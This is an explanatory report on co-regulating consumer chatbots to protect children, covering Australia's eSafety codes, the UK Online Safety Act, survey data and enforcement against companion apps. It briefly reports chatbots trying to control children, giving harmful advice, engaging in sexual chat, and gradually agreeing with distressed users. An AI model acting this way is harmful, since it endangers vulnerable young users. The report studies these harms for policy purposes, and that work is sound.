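# Co-regulation of consumer AI: what industry codes and the UK Online Safety Act show about protecting children from chatbot harms

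## What is co-regulation, and why is it proposed for chatbots?

In co-regulation, companies or their trade associations draft rules, and a government regulator approves and enforces them. Governments have used it for broadcasting, telecommunications, financial services and supermarket pricing. In March 2026 Australia extended it to AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, to keep children away from pornography, material that encourages self-harm and similar dangers. On 25 November 2026, the Australian Parliament voted to replace the country's industry codes with a statutory duty of care, which legally requires services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The record on chatbots is therefore short, and much of the evidence about sharing rule-making with online companies comes from social media and from the UK, where the Online Safety Act 2023 divides the work differently.

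### Who writes the rules

Regulators tend to think of their options as a scale. In *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016), the UK communications regulator Ofcom sets out a scale that runs from no regulation to self-regulation, co-regulation and full statutory intervention. Under self-regulation, an industry runs its own scheme without formal oversight, while co-regulation adds some statutory control. Ofcom's Australian counterpart, ACMA (2014), sorted the same options by the document each one produces. In its version, self-regulation produces guidelines that an industry writes and polices itself, co-regulation produces a code that the industry writes and the regulator registers, and direct regulation produces a standard that the regulator writes.

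The theory behind much of this comes from Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) defines co-regulation as an industry association regulating its members while government oversees or ratifies what it does. One of their examples is the code for computerised checkouts in Australian supermarkets, which the retailers' association negotiated with the Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups. Under the code, a shopper who finds that the checkout has charged the wrong price gets the item free. The retailers had a good reason to agree, because a bill before one Australian parliament would have made them put a price on every item.

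Australia's online safety codes fit the definition. Industry associations draft them, and they become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers them. The UK Act does not quite fit, because Ofcom drafts the codes of practice, while each company assesses the risks of its own service and chooses its measures. "Shared responsibility" describes this better than co-regulation in the strict sense. The closest model in Ayres and Braithwaite is a system of default rules, where the regulator publishes standard requirements and a firm may propose its own instead, although their model requires the regulator to approve the substitute.

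This difference changes where a conflict of interest can arise. In Australia, a company can press for a weaker rule while its industry association is drafting the code. A company in the UK cannot write the code, but it can rate its own risks too low.

### Chatbots and the children who use them

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for eSafety, sorts chatbots by how companies market them. Companies market AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as tools for homework, searching and writing, and companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, as friends, confidants or romantic partners. The researchers surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026. eSafety reported that 79% had used an assistant or a companion. Only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety estimates is equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally.

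The marketing is a poor guide to what children do. Half of those who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, such as advice about their health or a chat about their feelings, compared with 45% of those who had used a companion. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children may not have wanted to admit to personal use of a companion, or that the questions missed some of it. Given the number of users of each, these shares mean that about 39% of all the children surveyed had used an assistant for something personal, and fewer than 4% had used a companion that way. A rule that covered only companions would leave out most of these conversations.

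Companion users were still more likely to socialise with the chatbot, for instance by role playing or flirting (43%, against 28% of assistant users), while assistant users were more likely to want advice. But these companion figures come from only 77 children.

British figures are similar on overall use. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), dated 24 November, compares children with "two thirds of adults" in its headline. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and that 81% of those who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% gave schoolwork as a reason and 9% gave company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% figure to ages 11 to 17 instead.

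That 9% is much lower than the Australian 50%, probably because the questions differ. Ofcom counted children who named companionship as a reason for use, whereas eSafety counted any child who had ever asked for advice about a health worry or a difficult situation. In another UK survey, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 23% of child users had sought advice from a chatbot.

In the Australian survey, one in five users had encountered something potentially harmful. The most common complaint was that a chatbot had tried to control the child (13%). Others described hateful remarks about a group of people (9%) or harmful advice (6%), and 5% of teenage users reported pornography or sexual chat. These are children's own accounts, from a panel of families who volunteer for online research, and do not establish that the children were harmed as a result. The children answered before 9 March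 2026, when the Australian codes began to cover chatbots, so their answers are only a baseline for measuring the codes' effect.

Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an AI assistant. This is a fairly strong reason not to leave the matter to families.

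Other harms build up slowly. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, raises a concern about how conversations develop over time. A child might come to rely on a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends, even though none of its replies breaks a rule. Nobody yet knows how common this is.

### The case for sharing the work

Companies know their products better than any regulator does. A chatbot company can study its own logs, test a model before release and change how it responds, while a regulator mostly sees the finished service from outside. Braithwaite saw the same gap in the drug industry. An American pharmaceutical firm sent three of its own inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew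 when to expect the visit. This example covers only one subsidiary, so it shows what a willing company can do, not what companies usually do.

Another attraction of co-regulation is that an industry code may be faster than an Act of Parliament. Legislators are slow to pass new rules and slower still to remove old ones, while AI companies release new models several times a year. Ayres and Braithwaite make an argument about speed, but for a different scheme called enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rulebook and the regulator approves it and can prosecute breaches. They expect this to be quick because people inside one firm can agree sooner than a whole industry can. An industry code needs the industry-wide agreement they wanted to avoid, so their argument does not fully apply to it.

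Co-regulation may also make companies more committed to the rules. An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged its research results, it was the Health Department's job to catch it. Ayres and Braithwaite think people find it harder to shrug off a rule in this way when they have written it themselves. That seems plausible for a large company that helped draft the code, but a small companion app that took no part in the drafting has no such commitment to it.

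In *Factors in determining regulatory form*, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) also lists practical advantages that advocates claim, including lower administrative costs and faster complaint handling.

### The case against

The main objection, which Ayres and Braithwaite state themselves, is that corporations may be more capable than government of policing their own conduct but are "not necessarily more willing". A firm left to volunteer will stop the violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing, but will commonly ignore advice that goes much beyond that. In a note in the UK Parliament's *Media convergence* report, Ofcom likewise observed that self-regulation relies on companies' incentives lining up closely with the public interest. That is doubtful for companion chatbots, because the attachment that worries regulators when a child forms it also keeps a customer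 coming back.

If companies are unwilling, their drafts are likely to be weak. *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people*, by the advocacy group Reset.Tech Australia, compares the online codes that Australian industry was then drafting with codes that regulators had written elsewhere. The regulators' codes required maximum privacy settings for everyone under 18, while the industry draft required them only for those under 16. The industry draft also left room for companies to collect children's precise location. Reset.Tech campaigns for rules written by regulators and picked its own examples, but anyone can check the texts, and the industry draft was weaker on these points. The group also found that 21% of adults trusted social media companies to write their own codes, but that is evidence of public confidence, not of the drafts' quality.

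Co-regulation can also delay rules. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that firms worried about cost will submit rules that are too lax, and that a long round of redrafting will follow. They also cite modelling by Langbein and Kerwin which suggests that holding out can be rational even for a firm that would gain from complying, because negotiation postpones the expense and may win concessions, unless penalties rise while the firm waits.

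Co-regulation of chatbots seems at odds with the Australian government's own guidance. As the ALRC summarises it, officials should consider direct regulation when a problem is high-risk or an industry has a history of flagrant breaches, and self-regulation, and by extension co-regulation, when there are no major public health and safety concerns. Children who may be talking to a chatbot about self-harm do not obviously meet that second condition. Australia used codes anyway partly because the system for them already existed. Its codes on age-restricted material apply to several kinds of online service, and chatbots were included as one of them.

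### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite propose that regulators hold penalties in reserve for firms unwilling to comply, and apply them in order from mildest to most severe. They call this an enforcement pyramid.

Suppose an inspector finds a blocked fire exit in a nursing home. She first explains the danger and asks the manager to clear it. If the manager doesn't, she sends a warning letter, and then the regulator imposes a civil fine. Continued refusal leads to criminal prosecution, then temporary suspension of the home's licence, and finally permanent loss of it. If the manager starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. These steps are pictured as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion, and they end there because the manager knows that refusing would bring tougher measures.

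A single devastating penalty would work less well. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely use it, because the public would accept it only in an extreme case, and the station's owners know this. A regulator whose only power over a popular chatbot was to block it for everyone would face the same problem. A pyramid is also too weak if its heaviest fine is smaller than the profit from breaking the rule, because a bold firm will pay the fine and carry on.

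Ayres and Braithwaite describe another pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation and then two forms of direct regulation, the harsher of which leaves officials no discretion over punishment. Co-regulation belongs at about the level of enforced self-regulation. On this view, an industry keeps co-regulation only as long as it performs well. Australia's vote in November 2026 can be read as a step up this pyramid.

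Regulators have found the theory's gradual escalation hard to carry out. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the idea, warns that money will capture any scheme that involves only the state and business. He wants third parties involved too, as consumer groups were for the checkout code.

### When co-regulation should work

This literature points to four conditions, although no single author sets them out in quite this form:

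1. The regulator can identify the firms that matter, and the rules cover nearly all of them.
2. People outside a firm can observe whether it complies.
3. Firms believe that something worse will follow if they do not comply.
4. The regulator has the staff, skill and powers to check.

The usual Australian reference on identifiable firms is ACMA's *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015, first published in 2010). In the ALRC's summary, the favourable conditions include a small number of companies that cover most of the market, similar products and a shared interest in making the scheme work. Ofcom's *Criteria for promoting effective co and self-regulation* also include near-universal participation. Assistants come close to meeting these conditions, since ChatGPT had reached 70% of the children in the Australian survey and no other assistant had reached more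 than 20%. Companion apps are too fragmented to fit them. Character.AI led with 5%, and none of the ten others named in the survey exceeded 2%. ACMA also counts low barriers to entry as favourable, which seems questionable here because they let new apps appear faster than anyone can enrol them in a code.

Whether outsiders can observe compliance depends a good deal on how the rule is worded. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of the law that company accounts must be "true and fair", which prosecutors struggled with because a company could always find an eminent accountant to defend its figures. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot checks a user's age before any sexual conversation. But if the rule says only that the chatbot must be suitable for children, the company can look for an expert to say that it is.

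A threat is needed because firms compete. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a firm that spends money on restraint and gets nothing back will lose out to cheaper rivals, so something outside the market has to make restraint pay. Lenox calls future government regulation the most obvious source of that pressure. The government must be able to use the measure it threatens, for the same reason that the television regulator's single power fails.

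Checking depends partly on money, and Ofcom's criteria include adequate funding and staff as well as audits by the regulator. But no regulator can watch everything. Ayres and Braithwaite report that even in nuclear power, the US government monitored only 1 or 2% of safety-related activities in a year. They therefore propose that the regulator audit each firm's internal compliance team and do fewer inspections itself. The head of that team would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the team's advice, and failing to do so would be a crime.

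## How does an Australian industry code become law, and what does it ask of chatbots?

The Online Safety Act 2021, the law behind Australia's industry codes, divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores and internet providers. A registered code binds every company in its section that serves people in Australia, even if the company is foreign or belongs to no industry association.

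### From request to registration

The eSafety Commissioner starts by sending a notice to the associations that represent a section of the online industry. The notice sets out what the code must achieve and when the draft is due. For the codes that now cover chatbots, eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) lists two aims: to keep children in Australia away from pornography and other age-restricted material, and to give all users tools for limiting what they see.

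The associations then write a draft and consult eSafety, other companies and the public. In the chatbot round, they took public submissions from 22 October to 22 November 2024 and invited more than 250 interested parties to comment.

Five associations drafted the codes. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI) represents Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, among others, and the other four represent telecommunications, electronics and video game companies. Several of the members that eSafety names make AI assistants, but none specialises in companion chatbots like Character.AI or Replika. Companies that make companion apps may therefore have had little part in writing the code they have to follow.

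The Commissioner can register a draft only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". In both rounds so far, she gave the associations her preliminary view and let them revise their drafts before she decided. If the final draft still falls short, she can refuse it and write an industry standard herself. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025), a standard is a legislative instrument that goes before Parliament and overrides any conflicting code. Codes and standards both take effect six months after registration.

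### What happens to a company that breaks a code

When a company breaches a code, eSafety can issue a formal warning or a written direction to comply. It can seek a civil penalty in court only if the company disobeys the direction. When a company breaches a standard, eSafety can go to court over the first breach without giving a direction first.

The maximum penalty is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a corporation. A penalty unit, which Australian law uses to scale its fines, was worth A$330 in December 2025, so the corporate maximum was 30,000 × 5 × A$330, or A$49.5 million. eSafety's announcements have differed on when this penalty applies. In June 2025 eSafety said it applied to any failure to comply with a code or standard, but in September it said the penalty applied to breach of a direction, which is correct for codes.

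A company that receives a direction can ask eSafety or the Administrative Review Tribunal to review it. eSafety can also ask the Federal Court to order a service to stop operating in Australia, but only if the company has broken a civil penalty provision at least twice in 12 months (for instance, by disobeying a direction) and the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

This is close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. A willing company gets a chance to fix its mistake without a lawsuit, but a company that doesn't want to comply can break the code without risking a fine until eSafety has investigated it and issued a direction.

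### The first round: two refusals and a delay

eSafety first used the procedure for the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* dates the first notices to April 2022, with drafts due that September and then, after an extension, on 18 November. The associations revised their drafts after further criticism and resubmitted them on 31 March 2023.

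The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, refused two of the eight drafts. The draft for websites, apps and file storage did not require services such as iCloud and Google Drive to detect known child sexual abuse material, meaning files already verified as abuse. The draft for messaging, gaming and dating services left the same gap for email and some partly encrypted messaging. eSafety called such detection requirements non-negotiable. The refusals are good evidence for the worry that industry drafts will be weak, because this material is illegal and companies had several earlier chances to improve the text.

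eSafety then wrote two standards, which did require services to detect and remove known abuse material where that was technically feasible and reasonably practicable. They took effect on 22 December 2024, a year after the five codes that the Commissioner had accepted. Refusal produced stronger rules, but at the cost of a year.

One of the two, eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), has a category for "high impact" generative AI services. The associations later used the same category, with a different list of material, in their own code for chatbots.

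Inman Grant judged that the search engine draft was no longer fit for purpose because companies had just announced that they were building generative AI into search. ChatGPT had appeared on 30 November 2022, twelve days after the extended deadline for the first drafts. eSafety gave the associations four weeks to revise the code and registered it on 12 September 2023, 88 days after the other five. Generative AI was the only reason eSafety gave for holding it back.

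Under the registered version, a search engine must keep child sexual abuse material out of its AI-written answers and make clear when a user is dealing with an AI feature. Three months is quick for a change of that size, but the timing was lucky because the draft was still awaiting a decision when the technology changed. If it had changed a few months later, eSafety would have had to reopen a registered code.

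### The second round: July 2024 to March 2026

The second round dealt with material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, and it produced the codes that cover chatbots.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | eSafety asks for drafts by 19 December |
| 13 December 2024 | eSafety extends the deadline to 28 February 2025 |
| 28 February and 27 March 2025 | The associations submit their drafts, with the app store code last |
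| 20 April 2025 | The Commissioner tells them that the drafts fall short |
| 20 May 2025 | Final drafts are due |
| 27 June 2025 | The Commissioner registers the codes for search engines, hosting services and internet providers |
| 9 September 2025 | She registers the other six, including those that cover chatbots |
| 27 December 2025 | The first three codes take effect |
| 9 March 2026 | The other six take effect |

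The associations asked for the extension so they could take into account the minimum age for social media accounts that Parliament had just passed. When the drafts arrived, eSafety found that they did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children. The drafts also left parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default, and several key codes had no age checks.

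By June the dispute over chatbots had narrowed. The drafts had measures for companion chatbots, but these did not cover companions inside social media or messaging services. Inman Grant cited reports from school nurses, which eSafety described as anecdotal, that children as young as 10 were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots. She said she would write standards if the associations' next changes did not satisfy her. The codes she registered in September also covered companions inside social media and messaging services.

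The threat probably helped, since Inman Grant had already carried it out once. In the associations' joint press release, *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes*, DIGI's Jennifer Duxbury instead credited collaboration between government and industry. Inman Grant also praised the process in eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, saying that the result showed "how a co-regulatory approach can be successful". Still, the associations made the main improvements for chatbots after the regulator had rejected earlier drafts.

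The chatbot codes took effect 616 days after the request, or a little over 20 months. The first three codes took 544 days, or just under 18 months. Between the request for the chatbot codes and their registration in September 2025, OpenAI released o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and xAI added animated companions to its Grok chatbot. Agreement was still the faster route, as the codes refused in the first round took 32 months to become standards in force.

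The comparison with model releases is also a little misleading, because the codes define chatbots by what the service can produce and do not name any model. A new release is therefore covered from its first day. The delay mattered mainly because children used several generations of chatbots before these rules applied to any of them.

eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which holds the terms common to all nine codes, gave providers six months from the start date of 9 March 2026 to finish their first risk assessment. Until 9 September 2026, a provider that fell short was not in breach if it had reasonable grounds and could show eSafety that it was working towards compliance by that date. A stand-alone chatbot's first compliance report cannot be due before 9 March 2027.

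### Which chatbots the codes cover

Which code applies depends on where the user finds the chatbot. Stand-alone chatbot websites and apps come under the code for "designated internet services", eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025). eSafety's *Schedule 4* (2025) covers companion chatbots inside social networks, and eSafety's *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025) covers those inside messaging and gaming services. The main duties are much the same in all three.

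For stand-alone services, the code does not distinguish companions from assistants. It covers any service that lets people produce material with a machine learning model and that can produce one of five restricted kinds:

- pornography, mainly images and video
- highly explicit descriptions of sexual activity
- material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, or gives instructions for them
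- shocking or gratuitous images of real or realistic violence
- material that encourages people to kill or seriously injure someone, or gives instructions for doing so

This breadth is useful because many children also use assistants for personal matters. Coverage is narrower inside social networks and messaging services, where the chatbot duties apply only to features that simulate a friendship or an intimate relationship. The common terms expressly separate these features from "productivity-focused assistants". A social network considers a built-in assistant as just one of many features in its general risk assessment.

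A provider is also exempt from the chatbot rules if its controls make the risk of producing restricted material "immaterial". eSafety considers the consequences of such material almost always significant, so in its view the exemption applies only where a chatbot is very unlikely to produce it. It expects a general-purpose model to have filters on its training data, users' prompts and its outputs. It also notes that even services that ban the material usually carry some risk that users will get around the safeguards.

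The provider of a well-filtered assistant could plausibly claim the exception, and is the first to judge whether it applies. Under the code's general rules, the provider would still have to consider how likely children are to come across pornography or self-harm material on the service.

### How a chatbot gets its risk tier

Under the chatbot rules, a provider rates how likely Australian children are to generate each of the five kinds of material on its service. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that kind of material, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. The same chatbot can therefore be in Tier 1 for sexual text and Tier 3 for violent images.

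The provider has to consider the purpose of the service, its terms of use, the ages of its users, the number of Australian children active each month and any safeguards already in place. It must write down its method, use people with relevant expertise and record its reasons. If the result falls between two tiers, eSafety advises it to choose the higher one.

Some services skip this step. A chatbot whose main purpose is to generate one of the restricted kinds of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind. A provider could also skip the step by placing its service in Tier 1 before the code took effect and telling eSafety.

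The code gives no figures for high, moderate or low risk, so an Australian chatbot company can rate its own risks too low, just as a UK company can. The Australian company may also have influenced the code's drafting. Its rating is not final, because the correct tier depends on the code's criteria and eSafety can demand the company's reasons. But a company that puts itself in Tier 2 or 3 does not have to report this unless eSafety asks.

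### When a provider can block material instead of checking ages

In Tier 1, a provider must check that a user is an adult before letting them generate the restricted material, and must keep children out. It can do this when someone opens the service or only when someone tries to reach the material. The duty applies where the checks are technically feasible and reasonably practicable.

In Tier 2, the provider can either check ages in the same way, or prevent the chatbot from producing the material, test the model regularly and fix the problems it finds. None of the specific chatbot measures apply in Tier 3.

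Acceptable age checks include matching a photo to an identity document, estimating age from a face, checking a credit card and asking a parent to confirm the user's age. A provider can also rely on a check that another company has made. Neither a tick box nor a ban on children in the terms of use is enough. eSafety sets no minimum accuracy, and a breach is not proved by itself if some children get past a check.

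The codes treat blocking similarly. A single harmful reply does not put a company in breach, because the duty is to have adequate systems. That is reasonable for a product that generates new text each time, but it makes a breach harder to prove from outside. The code's guidance also allows for providers that do not control the model they use and will have to rely on other safeguards. This could apply to a small companion app that rents its model from a larger company.

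The Tier 1 age check does not make the chatbot safer. A provider can meet this duty while letting verified adults generate self-harm material, as long as it keeps children away from the material. Blocking the material does change the chatbot. Because safeguards count in a provider's risk rating, a company can move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 by adding filters, and then stop checking ages. This is a sensible incentive if the filters work, but the company also makes the first judgement about whether they do.

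### Crisis information

The codes set stricter helpline requirements for search engines than for chatbots. In eSafety's March 2026 press release, *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, Inman Grant said that a young person who searches for suicide or self-harm content will see a helpline as the first result.

The code for stand-alone chatbots has no equivalent. A provider in Tier 1 for any kind of material must set up a place on or through the service for safety information, including how to contact counselling and support services. The code suggests, but does not require, drawing attention to this information with measures such as pop-ups and notifications. It does not require the chatbot to mention a helpline when a child says they want to die.

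A chatbot in Tier 2 for self-harm may have to avoid encouraging suicide if its provider has chosen to block such material, but a reply that changes the subject would satisfy that rule. If the service is not in Tier 1 for anything, the provider does not need the page of support contacts.

### One companion app, from tier to tier

An imaginary app sells virtual friends and romantic partners to users who tick a box to say that they are over 18. Its chatbot will write explicit sexual scenes on request and can also generate pictures, with a filter that stops most nudity. The designated internet services code applies because the app is stand-alone. Its provider cannot claim that the risk is immaterial, and eSafety's guidance gives "virtual girlfriend apps" as an example of services that are more likely to be high-risk.

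If the app existed mainly to produce sexual scenes, it would be in Tier 1 for them automatically. Because it sells companionship more broadly, the provider has to assess all five kinds of material. A plausible result would be:

| Material | Risk | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual text | High (Tier 1) | Check age |
| Pornographic images | Moderate (Tier 2) | Check age or block |
| Self-harm material | Moderate (Tier 2) | Check age or block |
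| Violent images | Low (Tier 3) | No chatbot measures |
| Instructions for violence | Low (Tier 3) | No chatbot measures |

The self-harm rating is the most debatable. An assessor could reasonably rate the risk as high because the chatbot might refuse a direct request for instructions but gradually start agreeing with a distressed user over a long conversation.

The simplest way to comply is to check everyone's age at sign-up, which deals with the first three rows at once. The company might prefer to check ages only when a user asks for a sexual scene, because it would lose fewer customers. A 14-year-old could then keep a virtual friend on the app, but the company would have to block pornographic images and self-harm material and keep testing the model. Either way, the Tier 1 rating for sexual text means the app needs a page of support contacts.

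Now suppose the company removes the sexual scenes and adds a good text filter. The risk of explicit text falls to moderate, so the app no longer has any Tier 1 ratings. The company can stop checking ages and rely on blocking. It can also take down the support page, even though children can now join more easily. This seems to be a drafting flaw, since a lonely teenager may need a helpline whether or not the chatbot can write about sex.

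The company may later switch to a new model that users can more easily prompt into sexual role play. If that would move the app back into Tier 1, the company must do a new risk assessment, but the code for stand-alone services sets no deadline for it. The social media code allows up to six months after the change takes effect, by which time the company may have changed the model again.

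## What is the Australian codes' record on child safety?

By 20 November 2026, more than eight months after the codes began to apply to chatbots, eSafety had not publicly named a companion chatbot or an AI assistant in any enforcement action under them. Most of the public evidence about companion apps comes from four companies' answers covering July to September 2025, before the codes on pornography and self-harm material applied to the companies.

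### Questions to four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. The notices required a report on how each service met the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of steps that the government expects online services to take. eSafety issued them under a power separate from the codes, section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. It said at the time that a company could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for not complying.

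The companies had to explain how they checked ages, enforced their terms of use, trained and tested their models, and screened users' messages and the chatbot's replies. They also had to say how many people worked on safety. eSafety published a summary, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, in March 2026.

eSafety chose four of the companion services most popular with Australian children, but even these reach few of them. In its survey, 5% of children had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. The last two figures come from about eight and six children. No AI assistant received a notice in this round, although far more children use assistants.

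eSafety also ran no technical tests of its own, so the findings are what the companies reported about themselves. A company has little reason to invent a gap in its own safeguards, which makes the admissions more credible than the claims.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Points users to help with self-harm | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
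| Screens users' messages | All models | Some models | Some models | Some models, for child abuse only |
| Screens the chatbot's replies | All relevant models | Most relevant models | Some models | No |
| Tests models for safety failures | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |
| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

### Age checks

All four companies relied on app store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both. The ratings did little because Apple's store enforced them only when a parent had turned on parental controls. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi banned or suspended users they found to be underage, but Chai took no action against them.

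Character.AI had a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notification after an hour of use. But a 13-year-old who claimed to be an adult would have got the adult version.

Chub AI said it had blocked all explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. Yet Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted this content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN". A VPN hides a user's location, so Chub AI was telling users how to get around its own block.

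### Conversations about self-harm

Character.AI directed users to support when their messages matched a list of terms about suicide and self-harm. In the under-18 version, it also scanned the chatbot's replies. A list of terms will miss a child who describes despair in other words, but none of the other companies could show that they did as much.

eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. Chub AI did not look for it at all. Nomi said that its language model learned in training to notice distress and respond with empathy, which is hard for anyone outside the company to check. Chai's case is less clear, because the company also said that it passed flagged messages to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety published this answer alongside its finding without reconciling the two.

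None of the four used sentiment analysis, which tracks whether the mood of a conversation is turning negative. Chai said the technique was unsuitable for fiction. That is fair for role play, because a grim scene may not mean that the user is unhappy. But the objection does not help a child who is unhappy.

Inman Grant said in eSafety's press release on the findings that the codes require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, but for stand-alone chatbots this requirement applies only to those in Tier 1.

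### Filters, testing and staff

A companion app may run one model for text, another for images and several more for different users, so eSafety reported the share of each company's models that had filters. That share can be misleading because one model may handle most of the conversations. Nomi did not screen users' messages for self-harm or pornography on half of its models, including the one it had developed itself.

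eSafety's figures for Nomi's replies contradict each other. In one place it reports that Nomi did not check for self-harm on 17% of its models, and in another that it did not do so on 83%. For pornography the figures are 33% and 67%. Someone seems to have swapped the checked and unchecked shares, so even the regulator's published findings do not settle how much of Nomi had filters.

Chub AI screened no replies and instead chose models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. Chai screened replies from the models it hosted, but the outside partner that ran one of its models checked only what users typed. Character.AI said it screened messages and replies on every relevant model.

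None of the companies gave eSafety usable error rates for these filters. Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI used other measures, such as how much harmful material its filters caught. eSafety's findings show where filters existed but not how well they worked. This is a problem for the codes too, since a Tier 2 provider can comply by blocking material instead of checking ages.

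All four companies did some red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Nomi said it had held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Chub AI made no changes as a result of its testing during the three months.

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators. Nomi had seven employees and assigned none of them specifically to safety. A company that small can't do much moderation even if it wants to, and it isn't obvious how industry codes could solve this.

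The number of confirmed user reports is a poor guide to which service was safest. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports worldwide about pornography and 642 about self-harm, while Nomi confirmed none about pornography and two about self-harm. But Character.AI had far more users than Nomi and more staff to confirm reports.

### What the companies changed, and why

Each company made or promised changes around the time of the notices. The order of events matters for judging whether the codes caused those changes.

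| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | The Commissioner registers the chatbot codes |
| 1 October 2025 | Chub AI blocks users in Australia |
| 16 October 2025 | eSafety sends the notices |
| Early 2026 | Character.AI introduces age checks for Australian users and removes chat for those under 18 |
| 8 March 2026 | Chai reports that it no longer offers free access in Australia |
| 9 March 2026 | The chatbot codes take effect |

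By eSafety's own account, Chub AI left 15 days before the notices went out, although eSafety's press release presents these changes as following the notices. eSafety may have contacted the company earlier, or the company may have left because of the newly registered codes. Its exit removed the service with the fewest safeguards from the Australian market, at least for users who don't follow the company's earlier advice about VPNs.

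Chai's change came closest to matching the codes' timing. The company reported that free access had ended as of the day before the codes took effect. But requiring a subscription does not by itself verify a user's age. Chai remained available to download, and a child with access to a parent's app store account could still pay.

*Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that parents in the United States had sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had played a part in suicides. Those lawsuits gave the company a strong reason to stop children chatting, whatever eSafety did. The approaching codes may therefore explain the Australian age checks better than they explain the end of chat for under-18s. Ending chat for under-18s was probably the most important change, because Character.AI had more Australian child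 users than the other three services combined.

Nomi made the smallest change. It added a hidden instruction for its companions to reject child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm, and it promised "further age assurance functionality".

There is better evidence that the codes influenced Apple, a much larger company. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter age checks for downloading adult-rated apps in Australia, where the app store code was about to require such checks. The title of Apple's notice, as eSafety cites it, also lists Brazil, Singapore, Utah and Louisiana, so Apple was changing its store place by place, probably because of local laws.

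The codes probably contributed to the improvements before they took effect, because companies knew when the codes would become binding. The notices made the companies describe their weaknesses, which the codes do not routinely require of services outside Tier 1. eSafety says it now uses what it learned from the notices to enforce the codes.

### Enforcement since March 2026

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* listed seven cases on 20 November 2026. Three came under industry codes and four under the standards that eSafety wrote itself.

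| Date | Service | Rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | OmeTV, a video chat service | Standard | Safety settings and handling of complaints |
| 2 September 2025 | Provider of "nudify" services | Standard | Child sexual exploitation material |
| 19 May 2026 | Another "nudify" service | Code | Age checks |
| 16 June 2026 | AI pornography service | Code | Age checks |
| 29 July 2026 | Telegram | Standard | Terrorist material |
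| 19 August 2026 | Roblox | Standard | Adults contacting children |
| 6 November 2026 | Unnamed service under the messaging and gaming code | Code | Risk assessments |

The list shows no penalties. The only case before a court is the one against Telegram, and it does not concern the new codes.

The first direction under the new codes, in May, went to a "nudify" service, which turns photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images. eSafety (2026) said the site was receiving nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. Its Argentinian provider had ignored eSafety's attempts to contact it, and the direction gave it 14 days to protect children from the service.

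In June, eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) gave the second provider until 16 July to comply. eSafety had placed the service in Tier 1 and found that it let people generate and view pornography without adequate age checks. The same Tier 1 duty applies to a companion chatbot with explicit role play, so the case shows how eSafety could act against one.

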